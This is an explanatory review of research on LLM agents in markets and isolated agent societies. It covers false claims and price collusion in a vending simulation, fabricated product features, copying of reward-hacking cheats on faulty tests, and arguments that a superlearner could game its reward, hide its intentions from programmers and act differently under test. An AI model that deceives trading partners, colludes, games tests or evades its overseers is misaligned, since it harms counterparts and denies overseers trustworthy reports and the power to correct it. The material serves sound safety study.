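*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents running competing vending-machine businesses in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Typically, four agents each started with $500, paid $2 a day in fees and tried to make as much profit as possible in a simulated year. They could email each other and trade stock or money. They had not been trained on an audience or told to revise their strategies, and their instructions did not mention deception or collusion.

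The researchers examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 leading models. A language model sorted the emails, and a program compared their factual claims with the simulator's records. By this method, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Such emails appeared in all 20 runs. With models from two other companies as judges, the rates were 11.5 and 10.4 percent.

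About two thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries, and about a fifth concerned collusion. In one collusion email, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a rival join other operators in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

Many of these false claims may have been mistakes. The researchers had reasoning summaries for 131 of the emails with false claims, and none confirmed an intention to mislead. Summaries can leave out intentions, though, and the reasoning behind 69 emails that had seemed harmless did show knowing misrepresentation. The agents could have checked their claims about payments in a bank ledger, and in 73 percent of the cases where such a claim was false, they had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. This looks more like carelessness or poor memory than a strategy for winning.

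There was also no sign that more capable models misled others more often. Among the 12 models that had also run a business without competitors, profit in that easier setting had almost no correlation with the share of misaligned emails (−0.07), though 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent and differed more between model versions from the same company than between companies.

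Agents were more likely to send a misaligned reply if the same partner had recently sent them a misaligned email. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12 percent chance to about 18 percent. Cheating can spread among teammates in a similar way. In the vending simulation, however, misaligned emails became less common over the year, so the replies did not lead to lasting escalation.

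### Competition, scarcity or a credulous customer

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on competition. It had language-model merchants write listings for products from real catalogues, and varied how many merchants sold the same product. Merchants rarely invented features when their product was distinctive, but did so much more often when they competed to sell the same one. Under competition, 63 to 80 percent of the features they added were false, even when they were told to be honest.

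Agents may also mislead others when nothing obvious requires it, so competition is not the only source of dishonesty. In a sustainability game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced what they would do next and then acted. They broke 44 percent of their announcements without permission to lie and 65 percent with it. Some of these agents may simply have changed their plans after announcing them, as Cicero could in Diplomacy.

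The evidence that scarcity has an effect is weaker. In the vending simulation, low stock multiplied the odds of a misaligned email by 1.58, but the link was weaker and no longer statistically clear when either of the other judges labelled the emails. The increase also seemed to come from manipulation rather than false claims. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, although it could be measured for only 196 emails.

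The client's credulity also helps explain the bidding results. The client had to rely on promises, and a bidder that admitted a shortcoming was competing against one that might not. Two human experts who read 50 of the transcripts agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96 percent of the time, so a person with the same information would have been just as easy to fool. Yang and colleagues found similar credulity in language-model shoppers. Given an honest listing and one with invented features for the same product, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the one with invented features at least 95 percent of the time.

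Customers can also misjudge a seller even when its prices reveal its incentives. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers in a market for repairs. A cheap repair costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while a thorough one costs 6 and fixes everything. An expert that charges 3 and 7 earns the same either way. One that charges 3 and 6 looks like a better deal, but it makes nothing on the thorough repair, so it has a reason to sell the cheap one. The customers judged experts by how low their prices were and ignored these margins, and over 16 rounds they never pushed the experts towards honesty.

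### Deposits, ratings and liability

If false claims are profitable because customers trust them, making them less profitable should reduce them. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using a market where GPT-4o played buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 on a genuine high-quality product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. When only customer ratings restrained them, sellers made an average of 45.8 counterfeit sales per run.

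In another version, sellers could back their claims with a deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as high-quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and took the deposit if it was false. If a share q of buyers challenge, a seller earns 6 − 8q dollars on average from a false claim backed this way, so honesty pays better once more than a quarter of buyers challenge. Counterfeit sales fell to 14.0 per run, while sellers' profits and buyers' gains both rose. The deposits helped much less when sellers received messages about a price war, reducing counterfeit sales from 9.8 under ratings alone to 8.0. There were only five runs of each version.

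Deposits work well here because the simulation settles every challenge correctly. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for a platform that never learns the truth and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. If D is the complaint rate, r the seller's rating from 0 to 1, and c the strength of the penalty, the seller's rating falls by

c · (1 + 3.6r) · max(0, D − 0.075)

A seller with a complaint rate below 7.5 percent receives no penalty, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Above that rate, the penalty for the same complaints is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with a rating of zero, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a strong flat penalty.

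The penalty took customers away from dishonest merchants, but by itself it barely reduced how much they fabricated. They fabricated less only when a drop in rating also triggered a note asking them to reconsider what they had done. If the note stayed in memory, the share of false additions fell to 16 percent for Gemma and 20 percent for Llama. If the note disappeared, merchants went back to fabricating as soon as their rating recovered, so honesty was a tactic for them and sales were their consistent goal.

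Even so, lost sales may not have been the main reason they changed. Yang and colleagues mention that showing the note in every round made merchants honest even when they lost nothing by lying, so the reminder may explain much of the change.

In the repair market, letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before, or see which repair an expert had carried out, made little consistent difference. Liability worked better in one-off dealings, where every customer took part when experts had to fix the customer's problem, though experts could still overcharge. Dishonesty almost disappeared when Erlei and Meub instructed the experts to care about fairness or about everyone's total gain. But in one-off dealings, experts told to maximise the total gain attracted customers with ruinously low prices, which would give a real business a strong reason to remove the instruction.

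## Societies of language-model agents cut off from human feedback

Agents that learn only from one another have nobody to remind them how people want them to behave. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a society must become less safe, because no society of agents can have all three of these properties:

- continuous self-evolution, in which agents keep learning from their own interactions
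- complete isolation from human labels, corrections and other outside guidance
- unchanged safety, in which agents stay as close to human values as they were at the start

The title refers to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that supplies many of the paper's examples.

### The argument for inevitable decline

The argument uses two ideas from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty, so a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the people an agent serves want bad news either bluntly or gently, with equal probability. The mutual information between the agent's style and their wishes is one bit if you can always tell from its style which they want, and zero if it would be blunt in either case.

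Wang and colleagues represent human safety standards as π*, a probability distribution over everything an agent could write, with most of the probability on safe text. They measure a society's safety by the KL divergence between π* and the distribution of what its agents write.

1. In each round, the society produces N pieces of text, perhaps filters them by its own criteria, and trains every agent to imitate them.
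2. No outside information enters, so the agents' new weights can reflect human standards only through their old weights. If Θₜ stands for all the weights in round t, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ), where I is mutual information.
3. Rare safe behaviour, such as refusing an unusual request, may not appear in the sample. If its probability is p, the chance that none of the N texts shows it is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in a thousand and N at 1,000, that chance is 37 percent.
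4. If the sample contains neither the behaviour nor anything similar, training makes the behaviour less likely on average, apart from a small error term.
5. The rarer the behaviour becomes, the more often it is missing. Eventually the society writes more unsafe text or keeps to a narrower range of safe text, and either change increases the divergence from π*.

### What the mathematics leaves open

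The inequality in step 2 rules out a gain in information but does not require a loss. If every agent copied itself exactly, the mutual information would never change. The loss comes from step 4, which is an assumption about how networks learn. The assumption is plausible, but a network can also keep a behaviour it has not practised. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, many old skills survived reinforcement learning. The paper's formal result is only that isolated societies "typically" become less safe, which is weaker than the impossibility claimed in the paper.

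Mutual information is also a poor measure of good behaviour. An agent could know exactly what people want and use that knowledge to manipulate them. Conversely, agents might become blunt with everyone because it is quicker. Their style would then carry no information about what people want, but it would still suit people who want bluntness. An isolated society can't learn more about human wishes, but it can still come to behave better by luck, or because its own interactions reward the same behaviour that people want.

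As one remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with the original model from time to time, and partly resetting them if they have drifted too far. This weakens their own case, because an isolated society could do it with a stored copy of the original model and no new human feedback. The resets would, however, limit how far the agents could evolve.

### How selection changes the odds

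The proof allows selection as long as the criteria come from within the society. The behaviour that appears in one text in a thousand becomes more common if the agents keep every text that shows it but only a third of the others. Its share of the training data rises to about three in a thousand, and the chance that a sample of 1,000 texts misses it falls from 37 to 5 percent. If the agents keep filtering this way, the behaviour spreads. With copying alone, its share drifts up and down by chance and may reach zero. Selection against the behaviour would remove it faster.

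*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of selection from those of copying. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, solved arithmetic problems involving five-digit numbers. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and had no information about how the market paid them, so they could not plan around the payments. In a control version, the researchers randomly chose which agents to remove and whose instructions to reword.

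| Market | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charge for each token (a short chunk of text) written | 37% | 10% |
| Random removal and copying | 38% | 67% |

Selection for short answers in the second market destroyed accuracy, even though the market did not penalise it, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Under random copying, accuracy seems to have risen, perhaps because Claude tends to make instructions more elaborate when it rewords them, but the rise was not statistically clear over ten runs. Copying therefore does not necessarily erode a useful trait, and selection can either strengthen the trait or, as a side effect of rewarding something else, remove it.

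### Signs of decline in practice

On Moltbook, agents invented a lobster religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it. Some added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation, and others welcomed a proposal to replace English with a system of 256 symbols. Wang and colleagues treat such cases as signs of decay, but they selected them without counting how often agents objected to similar posts. The religion may just be role-play. When one agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others gave the sound advice to replace it, but Wang and colleagues class the exchange as collusion. Readers also can't tell from the logs whether an agent was acting on its own or on a person's instructions.

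The paper's controlled tests are better evidence. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through 20 rounds in two kinds of society. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in memory. The researchers then gave the models 50 harmful requests, with added text meant to stop them from refusing. The harmfulness of their answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.6 to 4.1 under reinforcement learning, and more slowly with memory. Truthfulness fell in both societies, but faster with memory, possibly because errors built up in the summaries.

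These results resemble the loss of caution in single models that train on their own puzzles. They don't show that isolation was the cause, because Wang and colleagues reported no matching society that received human feedback. A starting score of 3.6 also means the attack had overcome much of the model's caution before the rounds began.

### When breaking a rule pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the experience recorded in an agent's prompt can outweigh its earlier training, even while its weights stay frozen. An agent may learn that breaking a rule brings it rewards, or it may see other agents break the rule and succeed.

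They tested the first route with 64 prompts based on 16 situations. In one, a baker is told to buy flour only from Store A, but Store B is cheaper. Breaking the rule always earned more, and each prompt included the agent's earlier choices and rewards. Some models had received extra training to follow such rules, using either DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model broke the rule.

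| Model | Extra training | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 29.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 23.4% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 18.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 7.8% | 20.3% |

Every model broke the rule more often by the sixth round, but extra training still reduced violations. Llama trained with GRPO broke the rule in 13 of 64 cases, compared with 47 without it. Han and colleagues deliberately made the situations morally neutral, so an agent's willingness to buy cheaper flour is weak evidence of whether it would hurt someone for a reward.

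In a second test, models worked on easy math problems before hard ones and could pay to use a tool. Over four rounds, the GRPO-trained Qwen model's accuracy on the hard problems fell from 83 to 54 percent. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to its tool use falling from 8 percent to zero. The decline in tool use can explain at most about 8 of the 29 percentage points.

An experiment testing the second route had eight Qwen agents decide in each round whether to collude, then showed every agent what the others had done and the result. Colluding raised an agent's capital by 20 percent if enough agents joined and lowered it by 20 percent if too few did. Collusion spread over three rounds when success needed only two or four colluders, but declined, often almost to zero, when it needed six or eight. The agents were responding to whether collusion succeeded as well as to what their peers did.

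The same process could spread helpful behaviour. In one run that the study counts as collusion, the agents decided in each round whether to share information. Five of the eight shared in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents may copy a cheat even after somebody has rejected it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

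Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, or the cheat may simply show agents how to pass. There is evidence for both:

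- When agents working alone read that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy.
- Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.
- Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

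Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no code was labelled as accepted. Over three rounds, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some of this gap may exist because cheating was easier on some problems, which would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. The experiments in which Vaid planted the record are stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent.

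The cheating did not become a lasting value in the networks. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent baseline.

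### Copying that models learned from people

Selection can't explain how these cheats spread, because no agent in Vaid's experiments was copied or removed for its score. Vaid attributes the spread to conformity, which models pick up from human text and then from training that rewards answers people like. If so, human influence remains in a society cut off from human feedback, because its agents still have a human habit of following the group. This habit can spread behaviour that people have forbidden.

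But not all models trained on human text follow the group. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model.

Attitudes may also spread between models. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,500 games in which three models talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after each game, they measured how often a model agreed with statements expressing traits such as kindness or Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others). Llama 3.3's Machiavellianism score rose by 36 percentage points after it played with one malicious and one benevolent opponent, but by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant, when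 all three players had ordinary instructions.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also became more Machiavellian, by 25 points with the malicious player and 14 without. gpt-oss-120b's score barely changed, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell by 8 or 9 points in both settings. DeepSeek's increase among ordinary players suggests that competition can shift a model's answers even without a malicious player.

Repeating the original instructions made the result worse, with Llama's increase growing to 45 points. Those instructions described the model as a competitive game player and did not mention kindness. When the researchers also reminded Llama of statements it had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with respect, the increase shrank to 4 points. All these scores come from questionnaires given in the same conversation as the game, so they may reflect the game's tone more than a lasting change in the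 model's values.

### Cooperation that grew over generations

Isolated agents can also become more cooperative. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. All agents do better if everyone gives, though each gains in the short run by keeping its own units. No two agents met twice, so giving could benefit the donor only through reputation. Donors could see what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

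In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, language-model agents donated resources to one another for 12 rounds, after which the richest half survived. New agents replaced the rest, read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and cooperation declined slightly in all five GPT-4o runs. In the paper's examples, Claude's opening donation rose from 40 to 62 percent of its resources, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 to 6 percent.

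Whether cooperation grew among Claude agents depended on how much the first generation donated. First-generation donations averaged 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three runs where it grew, and 44 and 47 percent in the two where it failed. This fits a tipping point, though five runs are too few to locate one. In another version, agents could spend units to take units away from a stingy partner. This option helped the Claude agents somewhat but hurt the Gemini agents, which punished others in 14 percent of encounters.

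It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from selection. In Claude's best run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Each model may have been rewriting advice to suit its own tendencies. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out. A version with randomly chosen survivors, like the control that Pilgrim and colleagues used, would help separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting.

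Later studies of newer models have mixed results and use different tests, so none is a direct replication. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examined how models judge people who give or refuse help. Most model families were moving towards norms that support more cooperation, but a model that judges others by these norms may not donate itself.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a less hopeful pattern. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a collective or a selfish aim. Selection then worked through imitation, as 512 simulated users tended to copy whichever combination of model and aim earned more. In larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish, with low total payoffs.

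One of their games shows why group size matters. The game doubles every contribution and divides it equally among n players, so a contributor gets back 2/n of each unit, losing 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. The players are also anonymous, so they can't build reputations as they could in the donor game.

### Which values keep a community alive

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the agents' values through instructions and studied how those values affected a community. They gave 25 GPT-4o agents instructions that emphasised or removed one of ten basic human values, such as benevolence, tradition or power. The agents worked in three shared factories and needed about one unit of resources a day to survive. The agents could also explore, send messages, give resources away, attack one another or merge factories.

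Food was scarce by design. A factory with n workers ran at 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))) of its capacity, and the three factories together could produce at most 25 units of food a day. If the 25 agents spread out evenly, they would produce about 17 units and need about 25. They started with reserves, but in the long run they had to coordinate or lose members.

Removing benevolence made the population collapse quickly, while emphasising power kept it small. Removing tradition made the community more stable, even though tradition was associated with more cooperation. The population changed sharply once about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence, or once about three quarters emphasised power.

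Agents with good values did not always behave well. In GPT-5's labels of their conduct, emphasising power went with more betrayal and deception, but emphasising benevolence went with more flattery. Zhang and colleagues warn that the results depend on scarcity and on setting values through instructions, and that such values may not last.

The study also held the values fixed, so it can't show which would spread if agents copied the survivors. A community may need benevolence to survive, yet selection within it could favour agents that take food from their neighbours and outlive them.

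## Ineffable Intelligence: a plan for superintelligence without human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence. The London company plans to build a "superlearner", an AI that learns everything from its own experience. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to someone who knows his plans, Silver wants a superintelligence that never stops learning and works out the basis of all knowledge for itself.

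The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. According to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, this was Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major investment) and valued the company at $5.1 billion. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. The British Business Bank, a public development bank, invested $20 million. A government fund for AI companies also invested, but the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* doesn't give the amount because the fund treats such figures as commercially sensitive.

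Much of the public description of the plan comes from investors, who have a reason to present it favorably. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the system will use no pretraining, imitation or human data. They say it will start with elementary motor skills and learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* mentions "engineering environments". NVIDIA, an investor and technical partner, expects the system to learn through simulation and says it may need new network designs and training algorithms. Important parts of the design were therefore apparently still open in spring 2026.

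Huang and Lin's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which they rate above 5,000 on the Elo scale, compared with about 3,700 for the version that began with human games. StarCraft is a less encouraging precedent, since AlphaStar did very badly without human data. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) names three people who know this firsthand, having worked on AlphaStar with Silver.

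In their announcements, the investors and partners don't say what the superlearner will be rewarded for or how people would correct the system if it went wrong. Leaving out the reward is a serious omission, because the hide-and-seek agents put the same skills to quite different uses under different rewards. In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures says it "pushed hard on governance" before investing but gives no terms. When the cofounders joined in September 2026, the company confirmed their names and declined to comment further.

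It is also unclear whether the plan involves coevolution. Huang and Lin describe a single agent. Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that agents in simulations would pursue goals and collaborate, which leaves open whether they would compete and whether their results would determine which agents persist.

### The case for learning from experience

Silver set out the reasoning behind this approach a year earlier in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written with Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation alone is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. Useful human data is running out, and it doesn't contain undiscovered theorems and technologies. It also contains mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and more imitation would not have corrected it.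 People corrected such ideas by testing them against the world.

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This supports their claim that data from experience can outgrow human data, but it isn't evidence that a system can do without human data, because AlphaProof started with some.

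Silver and Sutton also want to change where rewards come from. Chatbot training usually relies on what they call human prejudgement, in which a person rates an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. An agent trained this way can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from people who ate the cake rather than from an expert judging the recipe.

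An agent that maximised a single measurement would be hard to steer, so Silver and Sutton propose letting users shape the reward. A neural network would combine measurements from the environment to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust the network over time. A stripped-down version for the goal "improve my fitness" might look like this:

reward = w₁ · (thousands of steps) + w₂ · (hours of sleep)

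lower level: the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward

upper level: the user's feedback changes w₁ and w₂

Suppose both weights start at 1. A day with 6,000 steps and seven hours of sleep earns 13, while a day with 12,000 steps and five hours of sleep earns 17, so the agent pushes the user to get up early and walk. When the user complains of exhaustion, the system raises the weight on sleep to 4. The first day now earns 34 and the second 32, so the agent lets the user rest. Capture the flag had the same two levels, but its upper level adjusted the rewards to win matches rather than to satisfy a person.

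The essay's proposal therefore includes human feedback. Silver and Sutton compare their agents to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, including experience with people. A superlearner could get its rewards from people without imitating them, but the company's backers don't say whether it will.

### The safety argument in the essay

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own leave people fewer chances to step in, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They also expect three benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward by trial and error. For instance, if a system told to make paperclips started to cause alarm, they could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's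 resources. And experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow an AI that is improving itself.

The last of these benefits shrinks if the agent learns in simulation, where a drug trial or a year of practice can take minutes. That speed is one of simulation's attractions. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, quoted in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), expects reinforcement learning to work well where experiments are fast and almost free, and less well where each one takes time and money.

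At the same event, Silver said that people should use the method where mistakes are small and an agent can learn from them to avoid big ones. Simulation is one way to keep mistakes small. Silver also based his safety argument to WIRED on simulation, saying that developers can watch how an agent in a simulation treats others, including less intelligent ones, before it has any power over people.

### Byrnes's objections

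Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, published a long reply to the essay in 2025, before the company existed. He agrees that agents of this kind will probably become far more capable than people, but he objects that nobody, himself included, knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent care about human beings.

Byrnes starts with two familiar ways that training goes wrong. In the first, an agent games its reward, as when a boat in a racing game scored points by spinning in circles while on fire. The second can happen even with a perfect reward, because these agents judge their plans with a learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong about plans they have never tried. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person's learned values reject it, and some addicts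 even take medicine that blocks the pleasure. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer would not want an AI to interfere with its own reward because it preferred its current aims.

Researchers deal with both problems today by watching for bad behaviour and then changing the reward or the training environment. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, and to be profitable, but it fails once an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers as an obstacle. An agent that expects people to shut it down or edit it can plan around this by hiding its intentions. In their paperclip example, Silver and Sutton assume that people notice the problem and that the agent lets them fix it.

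If you see a man queuing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get ice cream yourself, but this gives you no reason to care whether he gets any. Byrnes thinks most people care a little because human brains have social drives that make fitting in and being liked rewarding in themselves. Language models get something similar from pretraining, which turns what people wrote into what the model does. An agent with neither social drives nor this kind of pretraining would understand people without caring about them. It would cooperate when that served its goals and, in Byrnes's view, would betray people when it could gain by doing so.

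Byrnes then considers an adjustable reward that can mix a hundred measurements in any proportion. He argues that if every mixture leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help. In the fitness example, an agent that makes the step counter record 30,000 steps while the user sleeps for seven hours gets a reward of 37 with the first weights and 58 with the second, and changing the weights never makes real walking the better option.

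This argument is weaker than the others because, as Byrnes acknowledges, it depends on a particular reading of a brief proposal. Silver and Sutton's reward network also takes in the agent's interactions with the user, so it could learn to penalise a faked step count, but only if somebody notices the fake first. Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that the user's feedback can be treated as the agent's overall objective. In that case the agent does well whenever the user reports being satisfied, and deceiving or pressuring the user may be the easiest way to get that report.

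Byrnes also rejects several possible fixes. Controlling a hostile agent would require staying ahead of it as it keeps getting smarter. Rewarding only short-term results would remove much of the danger, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He still thinks a solution probably exists, because some very capable people are also kind. In his own research, he tries to work out which rewards in the human brain produce kindness.

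### Replies, and Byrnes's later view

In the discussion that followed, one commenter suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can reach extreme capabilities, in which case safety would arrive along with capability. Another replied that fixes tend to work in the kinds of situations where people have tested them and fail in others.

A commenter raised a different objection, doubting that an agent could learn to care about the world from its own rewards. The commenter thought such an agent would drift towards triggering the reward directly, and that concern for real outcomes would have to come from an outside process such as evolution or imitation. Byrnes answered that agents tend to want whatever has usually come just before a reward. An agent rewarded when somebody presses a button may want the button pressed without wanting to cut into the wall and short the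 wire. If the commenter is right, leaving out imitation removes one of the few known sources of concern for others, whereas if Byrnes is right, the choice of reward and environment matters more.

Language models have become much more capable while mostly remaining friendly. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Liron went back to Byrnes after being surprised by how capable and friendly Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was. The interview still covered why we should expect a "ruthless sociopathic" superintelligence. Byrnes's argument attributes language models' friendliness to human text, so that friendliness is poor evidence against it. It is also evidence that human text is worth keeping, which makes the company's plan to do without it look riskier.

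### What an agent without human data would lack

An agent that never imitates people doesn't inherit their vices or virtues, but it can still develop either on its own. The signalling robots evolved to mislead each other without any human example. Cooperation can also evolve where it is advantageous, as it did in the robot experiments where selection acted on whole colonies.

The virtues least likely to return are those that don't benefit the agent. The self-taught drivers in Tartu learned to avoid other cars but often drove past pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. People much weaker than a superintelligence would be in the pedestrians' position, with little to offer it and no way to retaliate. On this evidence, an agent trained without human data would probably develop the vices that are useful to it and lack some of the virtues people most need from it.

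That outcome is not inevitable. Designers can put others' welfare into the reward, and evolution did so in the game of Cleanup when all five players shared one reward network. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, a statement from another investor (Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues), compares the superlearner to evolution, which produced minds with no earlier intelligence to imitate. Evolution also produced compassion this way, so compassion does not require imitation. But it produced parasites and ambush predators too, and a company hoping for compassion would need to know which conditions led to it.

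### Whether simulated kindness can be trusted

Silver chose a good test. An agent may treat its equals fairly only because they can retaliate, but it has less to gain from treating much weaker agents well. It is hard to set up a simulation where the agent really gains nothing from kindness.

Suppose half the agents that a training method produces are unconditionally kind, and the rest are kind only when it benefits them. If kindness benefits the agent in 95 percent of simulated situations, seeing an agent act kindly in one of them raises the chance that it is unconditionally kind from 50 to only 51 percent. In a test where kindness benefits the agent only 5 percent of the time, the chance rises to 95 percent. But if the self-interested agents suspect a test and act kindly in 90 percent of cases anyway, it rises to only 53 percent.

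Repeating the test makes the result less likely to be due to luck. If an agent harms nobody in 3,000 independent simulated encounters, we can be 95 percent confident that it causes harm in fewer than about one in a thousand. This applies to real encounters only if they resemble the simulated ones. An agent that can tell them apart may behave quite differently in the real ones, and repeating the test doesn't solve that problem.

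An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* warns that language models already notice so much about their circumstances that people are losing the ability to see how the models behave when they believe nobody is watching. A superlearner would be easier to test in one respect, because it would not have read about AI testing or learned from human text that a world existed outside its simulation. But Ofria's digital organisms behaved differently under test without knowing anything, and a superlearner could learn to do something similar if developers kept correcting bad conduct in some recognisable settings and missed it in others.

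Evidence for Silver's view would have to come from situations where agents must give something up to be kind. Developers could place trained agents among weaker ones that hold resources the trained agents want but cannot defend them. It would be strong evidence if the trained agents left those resources alone without being rewarded for it, in worlds unlike the ones they trained in, and if more capable agents did this as reliably as less capable ones. It would also help if agents let people change their rewards when the agents could easily have prevented it.

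Byrnes's view would gain support if agents became less kind to weaker agents as those agents lost the power to retaliate, or if agents learned to manipulate the user's feedback instead of solving the user's problem. It would also gain support if agents found a new exploit after each correction to the reward.

Byrnes also expects agents to behave well until they can plan around their programmers, so good behaviour from today's agents would be little evidence against his prediction. This makes the prediction hard to refute early, though it could still be right. He has asked Silver to publish pseudocode (an outline of the program) for computing the reward. Other researchers could then look for ways to exploit the reward before any agent was capable enough to hide that it had found one.

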